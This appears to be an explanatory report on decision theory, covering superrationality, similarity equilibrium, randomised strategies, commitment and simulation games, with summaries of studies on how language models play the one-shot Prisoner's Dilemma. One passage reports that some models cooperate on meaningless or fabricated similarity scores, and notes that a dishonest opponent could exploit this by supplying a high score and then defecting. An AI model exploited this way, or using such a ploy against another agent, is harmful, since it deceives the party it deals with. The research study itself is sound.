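| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
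| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom strictly dominates the other two rows, and the column player's best reply to it is right, so standard game theory predicts payoffs of 5 and 6. Fourny's procedure instead deletes every outcome that gives a player less than that player can guarantee, and repeats the test on the remaining outcomes. The row player can guarantee 5 by playing bottom and the column player can guarantee 3 by playing right, so only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) survive. Among those, top guarantees the row player 6 and left guarantees the column player 8, which leaves only (6, 8). The row player therefore plays a strictly dominated row, and both players do better than in the standard solution. The row player doesn't switch to bottom to get 7, because the column player would have foreseen the switch and not played left. Fourny proves that the procedure leaves at most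 one outcome and that no other outcome is better for every player than the one it leaves. But it sometimes leaves none, and it covers only pure strategies in games without ties. It also relies on the link between choice and prediction that a causal decision theorist does not count as a reason for choosing.

### The case for defecting anyway

A CDT agent uses the same probability p that the other player cooperates when evaluating both actions. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p and defecting 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p. Learning that the other player is an exact copy may change p, but it can't make cooperating better than defecting, because the copy runs on another machine and the agent's choice can't affect what it does.

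As in Newcomb's problem, CDT gives different advice to somebody who can act earlier. Under CDT, whoever wrote the program should have made it cooperate, because that would have caused both copies to cooperate, but neither copy can cause the other to cooperate.

In Newcomb's problem, a player who may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. That argument is weaker here, because a copy can be quite unsure which of the two machines it is running on and still know that defecting gets it more points. It has a causal reason to cooperate only if it cares enough about the other copy's points, whereas very slight concern was enough in Newcomb's problem. If p is the probability that the other copy cooperates, cooperating loses it 1 + p points on average and gives the other copy 4 − p. It must therefore value the other's points at more than a quarter of its own if it expects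 the other to defect, and at more than two-thirds if it expects the other to cooperate.

Neal argues that people who are similar but not copies of each other should defect. He thinks their dilemma lacks an essential feature of Newcomb's problem, a prediction about the individual. If Sue is a fairly good simulation of Alice, she is an equally good simulation of any other embezzler of Alice's type. Neal compares the dilemma to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the opaque box is full if most of the player's population would take one box. Taking one box is then evidence about what such people do, but the predictor hasn't examined the player. Neal expects most people to see that they should take both boxes, and he thinks Alice should defect for the same reason.

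He works out how much Alice could learn from her own choice. She doesn't know what fraction of embezzlers cooperate, so she treats herself as one more observation. If her prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen fewer than 1,000 embezzlers, half of whom cooperated, then under EDT she should cooperate, because so much money is at stake that even slight evidence about Sue outweighs $1,000.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same calculation gives a very different result. An agent who initially thinks every fraction of cooperators is equally likely will assign a probability of 2/3 to the other player cooperating after cooperating itself, and 1/3 after defecting. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2 and defecting about 2.33, so EDT defects too. It would cooperate only if the agent's prior knowledge were worth less than one and a third observations. So in the ordinary version of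 the dilemma, EDT and CDT mostly agree when the players are strangers and disagree when they have some closer connection.

Neal also answers the objection that cooperators end up richer. If members of one population meet at random, they don't. Cooperators in his example average $1,000 less than defectors, because both meet the same mix of people. Cooperators can come out ahead if there are several groups and people meet only members of their own. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 90 percent cooperators and the other with 10 percent. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the averages are:

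| | Mostly cooperative group | Mostly defecting group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Defectors | 4.60 | 1.40 | 1.72 |

Cooperators are richer overall because most of them belong to the richer group, although defectors do better within each group. Neal thinks people should still defect, since they can't choose their group. He suspects that anyone who finds this wrong is objecting on moral grounds to players who care about nobody else.

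According to the tickle defence, Alice learns nothing about Sue by acting on an inclination she already knows she has. Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that the two may share a way of deliberating whose result neither can know until she has decided. Neal accepts that EDT and CDT can therefore conflict in the dilemma, and argues that CDT is right.

Neal's best argument against EDT concerns an election. A tolerant and conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, but most conscientious people support the conservative. The voter's decision to vote is evidence that other conscientious people will vote, and no evidence about anybody else. Under EDT, the voter should therefore stay at home, because voting would be evidence of a higher turnout among people who mostly support the conservative. CDT may also recommend staying at home, but only because voting takes time and one vote hardly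 matters. Neal finds EDT's reason bizarre, and it is certainly less attractive than EDT's reason for cooperating with a copy. The example doesn't apply to Hofstadter's argument, though, because he claimed only that people with the same problem must reach the same answer, and conscientious conservatives don't face the liberal's problem.

None of this settles the case of exact copies. The comparison with the impersonal problem doesn't apply there, because a copy's choice is as individual a prediction of an agent's own choice as there could be. A causal theorist who thinks two copies should defect therefore has to rely on the original argument that neither copy's choice affects the other's.

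### When the resemblance is partial

Most agents that resemble each other are only partly similar. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a solution concept for symmetric games that covers these intermediate cases. Suppose all players use the same strategy and one considers switching to another. That player assumes that a co-player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the current strategy. If no switch looks profitable under this assumption, the strategy is a "similarity equilibrium". When b is 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and when b is 1, it is superrational play.

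In the first case, a player can only switch from one action to the other, and the co-player follows with probability b. If both are cooperating, a player who switches to defection gets 1 if the co-player follows and 5 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4b. This is no better than the 3 from continued cooperation when b is at least 1/2. If both are defecting, a player who switches to cooperation gets 3 if the co-player follows and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3b. This is no better than the 1 from continued defection when b is at most 1/3. When b is between 1/3 and 1/2, a cooperating player would want to defect and a defecting player would want to cooperate.

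But Kundu and colleagues also allow a player to switch to a mixture, which changes both thresholds. Suppose that both players are cooperating and b is 0.6. Defecting outright would be worth 2.6, less than the 3 they already get. Defecting 10 percent of the time is worth 3.2 if the co-player doesn't follow and 2.89 if the co-player does, which averages to about 3.01. It's a small gain, but it means that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. With these payoffs, their general formula makes mutual cooperation stable only from b = 2/3, and mutual defection only up to b = 1/4. In between there is a single equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b):

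| b | Probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.875 | 2.86 |
| 2/3 or more | 1 | 3 |

A small chance of defecting raises the agent's expected payoff because the co-player copies the agent's probabilities rather than its actual action. Even a co-player who has also switched to defecting 10 percent of the time still cooperates in nine games out of ten, so most of the agent's defections meet cooperation. If the players shared a randomiser, so that they always took the same action after switching together, defecting 10 percent of the time would have an expected payoff of only 2.96, and the thresholds would return to 1/2 and 1/3. As with a predictor, the result depends on whether the other side has the agent's probabilities or the outcome.

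These thresholds, a quarter and two-thirds, are the same as the weights that a CDT agent who cares about the other player must put on the other's points in order to cooperate. If such an agent values the other's points at b times its own, it is indifferent between the two actions when the other cooperates with probability (4b − 1)/(1 + b). (This comparison is original.) An observer who sees two players cooperate therefore can't tell from their moves alone whether they are reasoning from similarity or being kind.

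Kundu and colleagues offer similarity equilibrium as a description of how language models behave, not as a claim about how rational agents ought to play. They point out that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect whatever b is. A technical limitation is that a three-action game resembling rock-paper-scissors has no similarity equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1, although every symmetric game with two players and two actions has at least one.

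### How language models play

To test the description, Kundu and colleagues had nine language models play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. With these payoffs, defecting gains exactly one point whatever the other agent does, and the two thresholds are both b = 1/2. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage, and that the other agent had been told this too. The model then gave a probability for each action. The researchers tested similarity levels from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, with ten samples for each decision.

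When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. With a score in the prompt, the models behaved in four ways:

| Models | Cooperation as the score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never at 0 percent to always, which they reach somewhere between 60 and 80 percent |
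| GPT-5.4 mini | Never |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent of the time when the score is 80 percent, then falls to 0 |
| GPT-4o | Randomises throughout, with a slow rise |

The six models in the first row seem to have worked out their choices from the payoffs. When Kundu and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation so that the predicted threshold fell to 20 or 10 percent, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once scores reached 10 to 30 percent. Multiplying every payoff by three or ten made no real difference, as the theory predicts. Gemini switched most sharply at 50 percent when it was set to reason at length. When given only a ranking of the outcomes, models tended to make up payoffs, usually the same 3, 2, 1 and 0.

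The models did not all use the same calculation, however. Most often they took the score as the chance that the other agent would copy them and assumed that it would otherwise defect, which makes cooperation worthwhile above 50 percent. A few responses assumed instead that an agent who didn't match them would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75 percent. Claude Haiku used this second method in one response at a score of 80 percent and valued cooperating at 1.6 and defecting at 1.4.

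Claude Haiku cooperated less at the highest similarity scores, which looks irrational if similarity is a reason to cooperate. One of its responses at 100 percent gives an explanation. It reasoned that both players think identically, that defecting is dominant for both, and that both will therefore defect. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned the same way. Both models accepted the first half of Hofstadter's argument and used it to predict mutual defection. This position is coherent, and it's the one CDT recommends.

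Kundu and colleagues also had another model classify the reasons given in the responses. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, and concern for total welfare was mostly absent. This is some evidence that the models cooperated because they expected the other agent to make the same choice, not out of kindness, although the reasons a model writes down may not determine its answer.

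Ten samples are enough to show that the big differences are real. If each sample were a choice of one action, seven cooperations out of ten would be compatible with a true rate between about 35 and 93 percent, and none out of ten with a rate of up to 31 percent. So Claude Haiku's drop from 70 percent to 0 is unlikely to be chance, but its true peak could easily be at a score of 70 or 90 percent. Repeating a prompt also doesn't show how the models respond to other prompts. When the experimenters described the agents as a certain percentage "different" or "dissimilar" rather than similar, Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only if the difference was 0 percent. When they told Claude Haiku which test the similarity score came from, its cooperation rose steadily with the score and no longer collapsed at the highest scores. The models were also chosen partly for their cost, so stronger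 ones may play differently.

The results for meaningless scores are more troubling. Some prompts said the score came from comparing two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls that an outside process had generated and assigned to the agents. Such a score is no evidence about how the agents play, but Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to it. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also sometimes cooperated when the prompt said only that somebody had computed a score and that it was unavailable.

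Kundu and colleagues conclude that a similarity score may work merely as a persuasive label. This is hard to judge from their prompts, which describe the coin tosses and then present the score as the actual similarity between the other agent's decision-making and the model's own. A model that cooperates may have failed to notice that the evidence is worthless, or it may have believed what it was told. In either case, a dishonest opponent could exploit it by supplying a high score and then defecting.

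Genuine scores can also mislead. Kundu and colleagues compared five of the models on four sets of test questions and found at least 62 percent agreement on all but *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. One of the five, GPT-5.4 mini, defects at every score, so other models could receive high scores for resembling a model that always defects. The models then played each other using the measured scores, with a payoff of 2 for full cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The average payoff was 1.73 with scores based on moral dilemmas and 1.02 with scores from *Humanity's Last Exam*. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62, because they thought they were much more alike than their answers were.

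### What language models say about decision theory

Researchers can also ask a model directly what an agent should do, and Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems to do this. Some questions test capability, such as whether a model can work out what a given theory recommends, while others test attitude. Kundu and colleagues reproduce a question from the dataset about two exact copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the first copy chooses before the second but the second doesn't see the choice. EDT favours cooperating.

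Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to give answers more favourable to EDT. Anthropic reported the same trend in its 2026 evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which Kundu and colleagues quote.

It is less clear that the trend is towards EDT in particular. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the evaluation, suggests that the models are moving towards some other pattern of decisions that a test of EDT against CDT can't properly measure. It also reports that Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly. Members of the dataset's team replied that EDT and FDT almost always agree on these questions, so the trend fits either theory.

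The team then looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't always give the EDT answer, and set aside 16 that also depend on something other than decision theory. One of these asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new agent will behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone could say no without any sympathy for CDT. FDT agrees with EDT on 13 of the remaining 17 questions. Opus 4.7's departures from EDT are therefore mostly departures from FDT too, and they give little support to the idea that it is really an FDT agent.

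A model's stated attitude may not match how it plays. The answers here are from Opus 4.7, while the Claude model that played the dilemma was Haiku 4.5, so the two results don't describe one agent. Even a single model may draw on what philosophers have written when asked about two imaginary agents, but on a textbook dominance argument when told to maximise points in a game. Kundu and colleagues could have compared answers with play directly, because five models both played the dilemma and answered a sample of the Newcomb-like questions. They used the answers to measure how much pairs of models agreed with each other. This doesn't show whether the models that gave more EDT answers were also the ones that cooperated, and five models would be too few to settle that.

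## Identical agents that do best by randomising

Two copies who play the Prisoner's Dilemma for 5, 3, 1 and 0 points do best if both cooperate for certain. This stops being true if the reward for defecting against a cooperator is large enough. Suppose it rises from 5 points to 8:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 8 | 1 |

Defecting still strictly dominates cooperating. Now let each copy cooperate with probability p, using its own source of chance. Both cooperate with probability p², which pays 3. One copy defects while the other cooperates with probability p(1 − p), which pays the defector 8, and both defect with probability (1 − p)², which pays 1. Each copy therefore expects

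3p² + 8p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 6p − 4p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 3/4, at 3.25, compared with 3 for certain cooperation. The superrational strategy is therefore a mixture that plays a dominated action with probability 3/4. All the arithmetic for this game is original to this report.

Randomising helps because two copies who make different moves earn 8 points between them, while two cooperators earn only 6. A small chance of defecting raises the average payoff whenever one defector and one cooperator together earn more than two cooperators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls a dilemma "pure" when no such mixture beats mutual cooperation. The version with a payoff of 5 is pure because a defector and a cooperator together earn only 5, which is less than 6.

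Hofstadter (1985) did the calculation for the pure version in *Metamagical Themas* and concluded that rolling a die added nothing. He left readers to work out a version with a stronger temptation. He had also asked twenty friends to play the pure version for real money, each choosing a single move to use against the other nineteen. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and six cooperated and got $15 each. One of the six, Chris Morgan, flipped a coin after he gave up trying to anticipate the others. If all twenty had flipped coins, they would have averaged $42.75 each, compared with $57 each if all had cooperated.

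In the similarity equilibrium that Kundu and colleagues propose, exact copies in the 8-point game cooperate with probability 3/4. If the other player follows a change of strategy only with probability b, the equilibrium probability of cooperating is (7b − 1)/(4(1 + b)) when b is above 1/7. For example, it is about 0.42 when b is 1/2. Cooperating with certainty is not an equilibrium at any degree of similarity.

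### Shared seeds, separate draws and public signals

The 3.25 figure assumes that the two draws are independent. Draws by copies of a program may not be, because a computer usually generates "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting number (the seed). Copies with the same seed draw the same action every time, so they never collect the 8 points. With p = 3/4, both cooperate three quarters of the time and both defect otherwise.

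The copies could do better than by randomising independently if they both saw a signal, such as a public coin toss, that assigned one to defect and the other to cooperate. Each copy would then get 8 half the time and 0 half the time.

| Source of chance | What the copies do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both cooperate | 3 |
| Shared seed, p = 3/4 | Always make the same move | 2.5 |
| Independent draws, p = 3/4 | Make different moves 3/8 of the time | 3.25 |
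| Public signal | Always make different moves | 4 |

Copies who are unsure whether they share a seed should randomise less. If they share one with probability s, the best probability of cooperating, p, is (6 − 4s)/(8 − 8s), which reaches 1 when s is 1/2. For larger s, they should always cooperate.

Sharing a seed hurts here because the game rewards players for choosing different moves. It would help in another of Hofstadter's games, proposed by his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty people each have a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who refrained get nothing. The best symmetric strategy is never to push, but Hofstadter worried about "reverberant doubt", where each player wavers slightly, realises that the others must be wavering too, and ends up pushing. Suppose that everyone has a 10 percent chance of giving in. If they waver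 independently, each averages about $132, because somebody will probably push. If they all give in or hold out together, each averages $910.

### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma goes further than the 8-point game, because the players get nothing unless they act differently. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom may reply by telegram within 48 hours at no cost. If exactly one does, that person wins a billion dollars; otherwise nobody gets anything. The players don't know who the others are, may not try to find out, and may not share the money afterwards.

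Replying weakly dominates staying silent, because it does better if nobody else replies and both options pay nothing if somebody else does. This is enough to tempt every player to send a telegram, and then nobody wins.

If each player replies with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly one reply is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹, because any of the twenty players could win and the other nineteen must stay silent. Raising p makes a given player more likely to reply but makes the other nineteen less likely to all stay silent. The probability of exactly one reply is highest when 1 − p = 19p, so p is 1/20. Somebody then wins with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38 percent. Nobody replies about 36 percent of the time, and two or more reply about 26 percent of the time. Each player has a 1.9 percent chance of the billion, worth about $19 million on average.

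The same reasoning gives a probability of 1/N for N players. As N grows, the chance of success falls towards 1/e, just under 37 percent, so a much larger group does almost as well as twenty people.

If the twenty players shared a random seed, they would all reply or all stay silent, and nobody could win. A public signal that named one of them at random would guarantee a winner and give each player a 5 percent chance of winning. The trillionaire's rules prevent this by keeping the players' identities secret. Rolling independent dice is the best symmetric strategy for players who have no agreed way to tell themselves apart.

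### Independence without secrecy

In Damascus and in the Adversarial Offer, a draw was useful only if Death or the seller couldn't foresee it. In the Platonia dilemma, nobody is trying to defeat the players, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can foresee their draws. For example, each player could decide to reply only if the last two digits of their phone number were between 00 and 04. Provided the players' numbers were unrelated, this would work as well as rolling a twenty-sided die, even if a predictor looked up the numbers in advance.

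The players would do better if the rules let them see each other's draws. The twenty players could publish their rolls and keep rolling until exactly one die came up right, which would take 2.65 rounds on average. In the 8-point game, each copy could publish a long random number and the one with the higher number could defect, which would raise their average from 3.25 to 4. A selfish stranger would gain nothing from seeing a copy's draw in that game, since defecting is the stranger's best reply to both moves.

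### The luring lottery

Hofstadter ended his June 1983 column in *Scientific American* with a real lottery. Anybody could enter by sending in a postcard with a positive whole number on it, and the postcard would count as that many entries. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries.

Ignoring the cost of a stamp, entering once strictly dominates staying out, because an entrant always has some chance of winning. But if 10,000 readers each enter once, the prize is $100 and each entry is worth a cent on average. They would do much better if each rolled a die with thousands of faces and entered only if one particular face came up.

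Hofstadter guessed that about 10,000 people had read the column carefully enough to consider this, and worked out that the best die for them had about 6,667 faces. That is fewer than in the Platonia dilemma, since a second entry only halves the prize. The figures for the other dice are original arithmetic on his assumptions:

| Faces on the die | Average number of entries | Chance that nobody enters | Average prize |
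|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.3 | 4% | $380,000 |
| 6,667 | 1.5 | 22% | $517,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | $485,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 61% | $346,000 |

With the best die, each reader's expected winnings are about $52, although the strategy assigns all but 1/6,667 of the probability to not entering, which is strictly dominated.

More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 asked for one entry, which alone would have cut the prize to about $883. Another 33 asked for a million entries, nine for a googol (1 followed by 100 zeros), and 14 for a googolplex (1 followed by a googol of zeros). Some readers filled their cards with nines or factorial signs, and a few used definitions from mathematical logic to name numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted anyone could tell which was the largest. He never found out who had won, and the prize was effectively zero. Many people who sent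 a single entry congratulated themselves on cooperating, which Hofstadter called "hogwash". He thought the real cooperators were those who had rolled a die and, in most cases, stayed out. A few readers wrote to say they had done this.

The result is weak evidence about how people behave when they want money, because sending an enormous number of entries was a poor way to win it. If everyone else sends M entries in total, n entries win an average of 1,000,000n/(n + M)² dollars, which is highest when n equals M. Against 2,000 other entries, one entry wins 25 cents on average, 2,000 win $125, and a million win about $1. Readers who sent a googolplex were probably competing to name the biggest number. But entrants who cared only about money would also have ruined the prize, since each would have wanted to send as many entries as all the others combined.

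Even willing readers would have struggled to follow Hofstadter's advice, because he published his estimate of 10,000 players only in September, after the lottery had closed. If they had used the magazine's circulation of about a million to choose the number of sides on their die, there would have been a 98.5 percent chance that nobody entered.

### Correlated equilibrium

Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, is a standard way to analyse signals that coordinate players. A device draws a combination of actions with known odds and tells each player which action to take. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. The device may tell each player only their own action, or it may send a signal that everyone can see.

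In the Platonia dilemma, a signal that names one person is a correlated equilibrium, because the named player wants to reply and the others get nothing whether they reply or not. The equilibrium is fragile, since any of the other nineteen could spoil the prize without losing anything. Rolling independent dice isn't an equilibrium, because a player whose roll means they shouldn't reply has a 38 percent chance of winning if they reply anyway. In the luring lottery, even a signal that names a single entrant isn't an equilibrium, because anyone else could enter once and expect $250,000.

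A correlated equilibrium never assigns a player a strictly dominated action. The public signal in the 8-point game is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, because the copy assigned to cooperate gets 0 and could get 1 by defecting. If each copy lost a point from mutual defection instead of gaining one, the game would be Chicken, and the same signal would be a correlated equilibrium, because the copy assigned to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and lose a point by defecting.

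### Complying after the draw

Hofstadter anticipated that players who rolled badly in the Platonia dilemma would want to send a telegram anyway, since staying silent guarantees they get nothing. He replied that somebody who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For people who doubted their willpower, he imagined a button marked "R" that rolls a die and irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't, though he thought a superrational player wouldn't need it.

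His reply is right about what it means to adopt a mixture, but it doesn't give a player who has rolled badly a reason to stay silent. Decision theories disagree about whether there is one. The payoffs below are for an agent who has drawn the less attractive action. CDT holds fixed the belief that the others will comply. EDT, on the reading used here, treats disobedience as evidence that every copy with the same instruction disobeys. The policy-level comparison is between the averages, before anyone draws, from always obeying and from always disobeying that instruction:

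| Instruction | CDT: obey or disobey | EDT: obey or disobey | Policy: obey or disobey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, after an independent draw | 2.25 or 6.25 | 2.25 or 1 | 3.25 or 1 |
| Cooperate, after a public signal | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 4 or 1 |
| Stay silent, after a bad roll in the Platonia dilemma | 0 or 38% chance | 0 or 0 | 1.9% chance or 0 |

CDT recommends disobeying in every row. Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh reasoned similarly. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that the others were like him, and calculated that he would earn far more from such a group by defecting. So he defected, and was indignant to hear that most of the others had too. The "R" button wouldn't help a CDT agent, who would choose to send the telegram.

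EDT supports obeying only in the first row. A copy that has independently drawn "cooperate" still benefits if the other copy cooperates, and its own obedience is evidence that the other will. Under the public signal, the copy told to cooperate already knows that the other was told to defect, so it gets nothing by obeying. In the Platonia dilemma, a player who loses the roll gets nothing by staying silent, so sending the telegram is better if there is even a slight chance that the others won't also send one. Even in the first row, EDT recommends defecting if the agent is already certain that both copies will follow the mixture, for the same reason as with the coin in Newcomb's problem.

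The policy-level answer, given by updateless decision theory, is to choose the best plan before seeing the draw and then follow it. The forum post *UDT1.01* illustrates this with a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. After tails, paying looks like a pure loss, but a policy of paying is worth $45 more on average than a policy of refusing. Cooperating after the public signal has the same structure, since a copy loses 1 point in one role and gains 7 in the other.

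Choosing one action at a time isn't always enough, even if the agent judges each action by its average payoff before the draw. Suppose a public signal labels the copies 1 and 2 but doesn't say who should defect. If a copy assumes that the other label cooperates, defecting averages 4 and cooperating 3, so it defects. If both copies assume this, they get 1 point each. *UDT1.01* describes the remedy of choosing an action for every possible observation at the same time. Of the four such plans here, the two in which one label defects and the other cooperates tie for the best average, 4. Identical programs will break the tie in the same way. But the number of plans grows extremely fast. With two actions and two possible observations at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ plans.

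A selfish copy may also have no reason to follow the plan once it knows its role. In counterfactual mugging, the $100 is money the agent itself might have had, whereas the 8 points after the public signal are real but go to the other copy. A copy that cares about the other has a simpler reason to follow the plan. Even by CDT's standard, it will cooperate as instructed if it values the other's points at more than a seventh of its own. After an independent draw, it would have to value them at least as much as its own.

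## Strategies that the other player inspects before play

A player who commits to a strategy in advance, and lets the other player see it, can gain from an action that would otherwise be a mistake. Conitzer and Sandholm illustrated this in 2006 with a game between a leader, who picks a row, and a follower, who picks a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
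| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up gives the leader one more point than Down in both columns, so it strictly dominates Down. The follower prefers Left against Up and Right against Down. If the follower can't see the leader's move, the leader plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2.

If he sees her action before choosing, Up still earns her 2, but Down now earns her 3, because he answers it with Right. She can do even better if he sees only her probabilities. Let p be the probability that she plays Up. Left is worth p to him and Right is worth 1 − p, so he plays Right whenever p is at most 1/2, assuming he breaks ties in her favour. Her average payoff is then 4p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + p, which reaches 3.5 when p is 1/2. If she doesn't trust him to break ties that way, she can set p at 0.49 and get 3.49.

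| What the follower sees | Leader's best strategy | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Up | 2 | 1 |
| The action | Down | 3 | 1 |
| Only the mixture | Up or Down with equal probability | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Seeing the mixture halves the follower's payoff, so he would be better off if she knew that he couldn't look.

Up dominates Down only if the follower's action doesn't depend on the leader's. A follower who sees the leader's action can choose a plan such as "Left after Up, Right after Down". Against that plan, the leader gets 2 from Up and 3 from Down, so Up no longer dominates. Foreseeing the guest's draw also gave the host an extra strategy, but that strategy hurt the guest, while the follower's extra strategy helps the leader.

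Game theorists call the leader's best commitment a Stackelberg strategy. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer accepts that it can be treated as ordinary equilibrium play in a larger game, in which the leader first picks her probabilities and the follower then responds, but argues that it is still worth studying separately. The ability to commit to a mixture never hurts a leader whose follower breaks ties in her favour, since she can always commit to what she would have played in a Nash equilibrium. But having to commit to a single visible action can hurt her, as it would a guest who had to name a hand before the host hid the coin.

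The leadership game has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Up corresponds to taking both boxes and Down to taking one, while Right corresponds to filling the opaque box and Left to leaving it empty. The follower earns a point for a correct prediction. The leader's extra half point from mixing corresponds to the $500 that a fair coin adds under the majority rule. But the follower moves after the leader has committed, so the leader's commitment causes the follower's response, and CDT recommends committing to Down or to the mixture.

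The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower has chosen Right, a leader who could still change her mind would switch to Up and get 4. With the even mixture, she would want to overrule her coin half the time. She can avoid the problem by sending a machine to play for her, if the follower can check how the machine works.

### When looking costs something

Checking usually takes some effort. Suppose the follower has to pay 0.1 points to look. (The calculations for this version are original.)

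If paying the fee reveals the leader's action, there is an equilibrium in which she plays Down with probability 0.9, and the follower pays to look half the time and otherwise plays Right. He averages 0.9 whether or not he looks. She gets 3 from Down, and from Up she gets 2 if he looks and 4 if he doesn't, which also averages 3. She has to play Up occasionally because if the follower were sure of Down, he would stop paying to look, and then she would switch to Up.

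If the follower pays a fee and sees only the leader's probabilities, she can't get more than 2. Any mixture that plays Up less than half the time earns her less than the even mixture, whatever he does. He therefore never finds her using a mixture against which Right is strictly better for him than Left, so he can't recover even a tiny fee by looking. But if he doesn't look, she plays Up for certain and he answers with Left. She can get the 3.5 points only when looking is free.

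### A robot that asks for a loan

Kovařík and colleagues find the same contrast in a game where inspection could benefit both sides. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a profit of $40,000. If she trusts it, the robot either splits the profit with her or steals the money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
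|---|---|---|
| Trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns Bob more than cooperating if Alice trusts the robot and the same if she walks out, so defecting is weakly dominant. Without inspection, Alice walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose that Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot before deciding. In the original version of such games, from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), the simulation reveals the exact action the robot will take. Ideally, Bob would always send a cooperative robot and Alice would always check it, for payoffs of 18 and 20. But if the robot always cooperated, Alice would save the fee by trusting it without checking, and if she always did that, Bob would send one that steals.

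The game still has an equilibrium that is better for both players than walking out. The payoffs imply that in this equilibrium the robot defects 2 percent of the time, and Alice simulates it 80 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it blindly. Alice averages $17,600 whether or not she simulates. Bob averages $20,000 whether his robot cooperates or defects, because a robot that defects gets $100,000 in the 20 percent of cases where Alice doesn't simulate it.

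Suppose instead that the simulation reveals only the robot's probability of cooperating, q. Trusting the robot is then worth 20q − 100(1 − q), or 120q − 100, to Alice. Bob can safely replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, since Alice won't walk out over a 1 percent risk. Alice recovers her fee only if q is at least 102/120, or 85 percent. But she has already paid the fee when she learns q, so she will trust any robot with q of at least 100/120, or about 83.3 percent. (The paper prints 83.5 percent.) Bob therefore has no reason to send a more cooperative robot.

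Against such a robot, trusting is worth nothing to Alice, and simulating it first costs her $2,000, so she is better off not simulating. But if she doesn't simulate, Bob does best with a robot that always defects. The only equilibrium outcome is that Alice walks out.

As in the leadership game, the size of the fee hardly matters. If Alice could see q for free and broke ties in Bob's favour, he would send the 83.3 percent robot and average about $33,300, while she would average nothing. With any fee, however small, Bob also averages nothing. He can randomise unpredictably, which would have protected a traveller in Damascus but here prevents a deal that he wants.

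### An option to trust less

Kovařík and colleagues then give Alice the option of trusting the robot only partially. She might, for example, secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each earn 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell which level of trust she has chosen.

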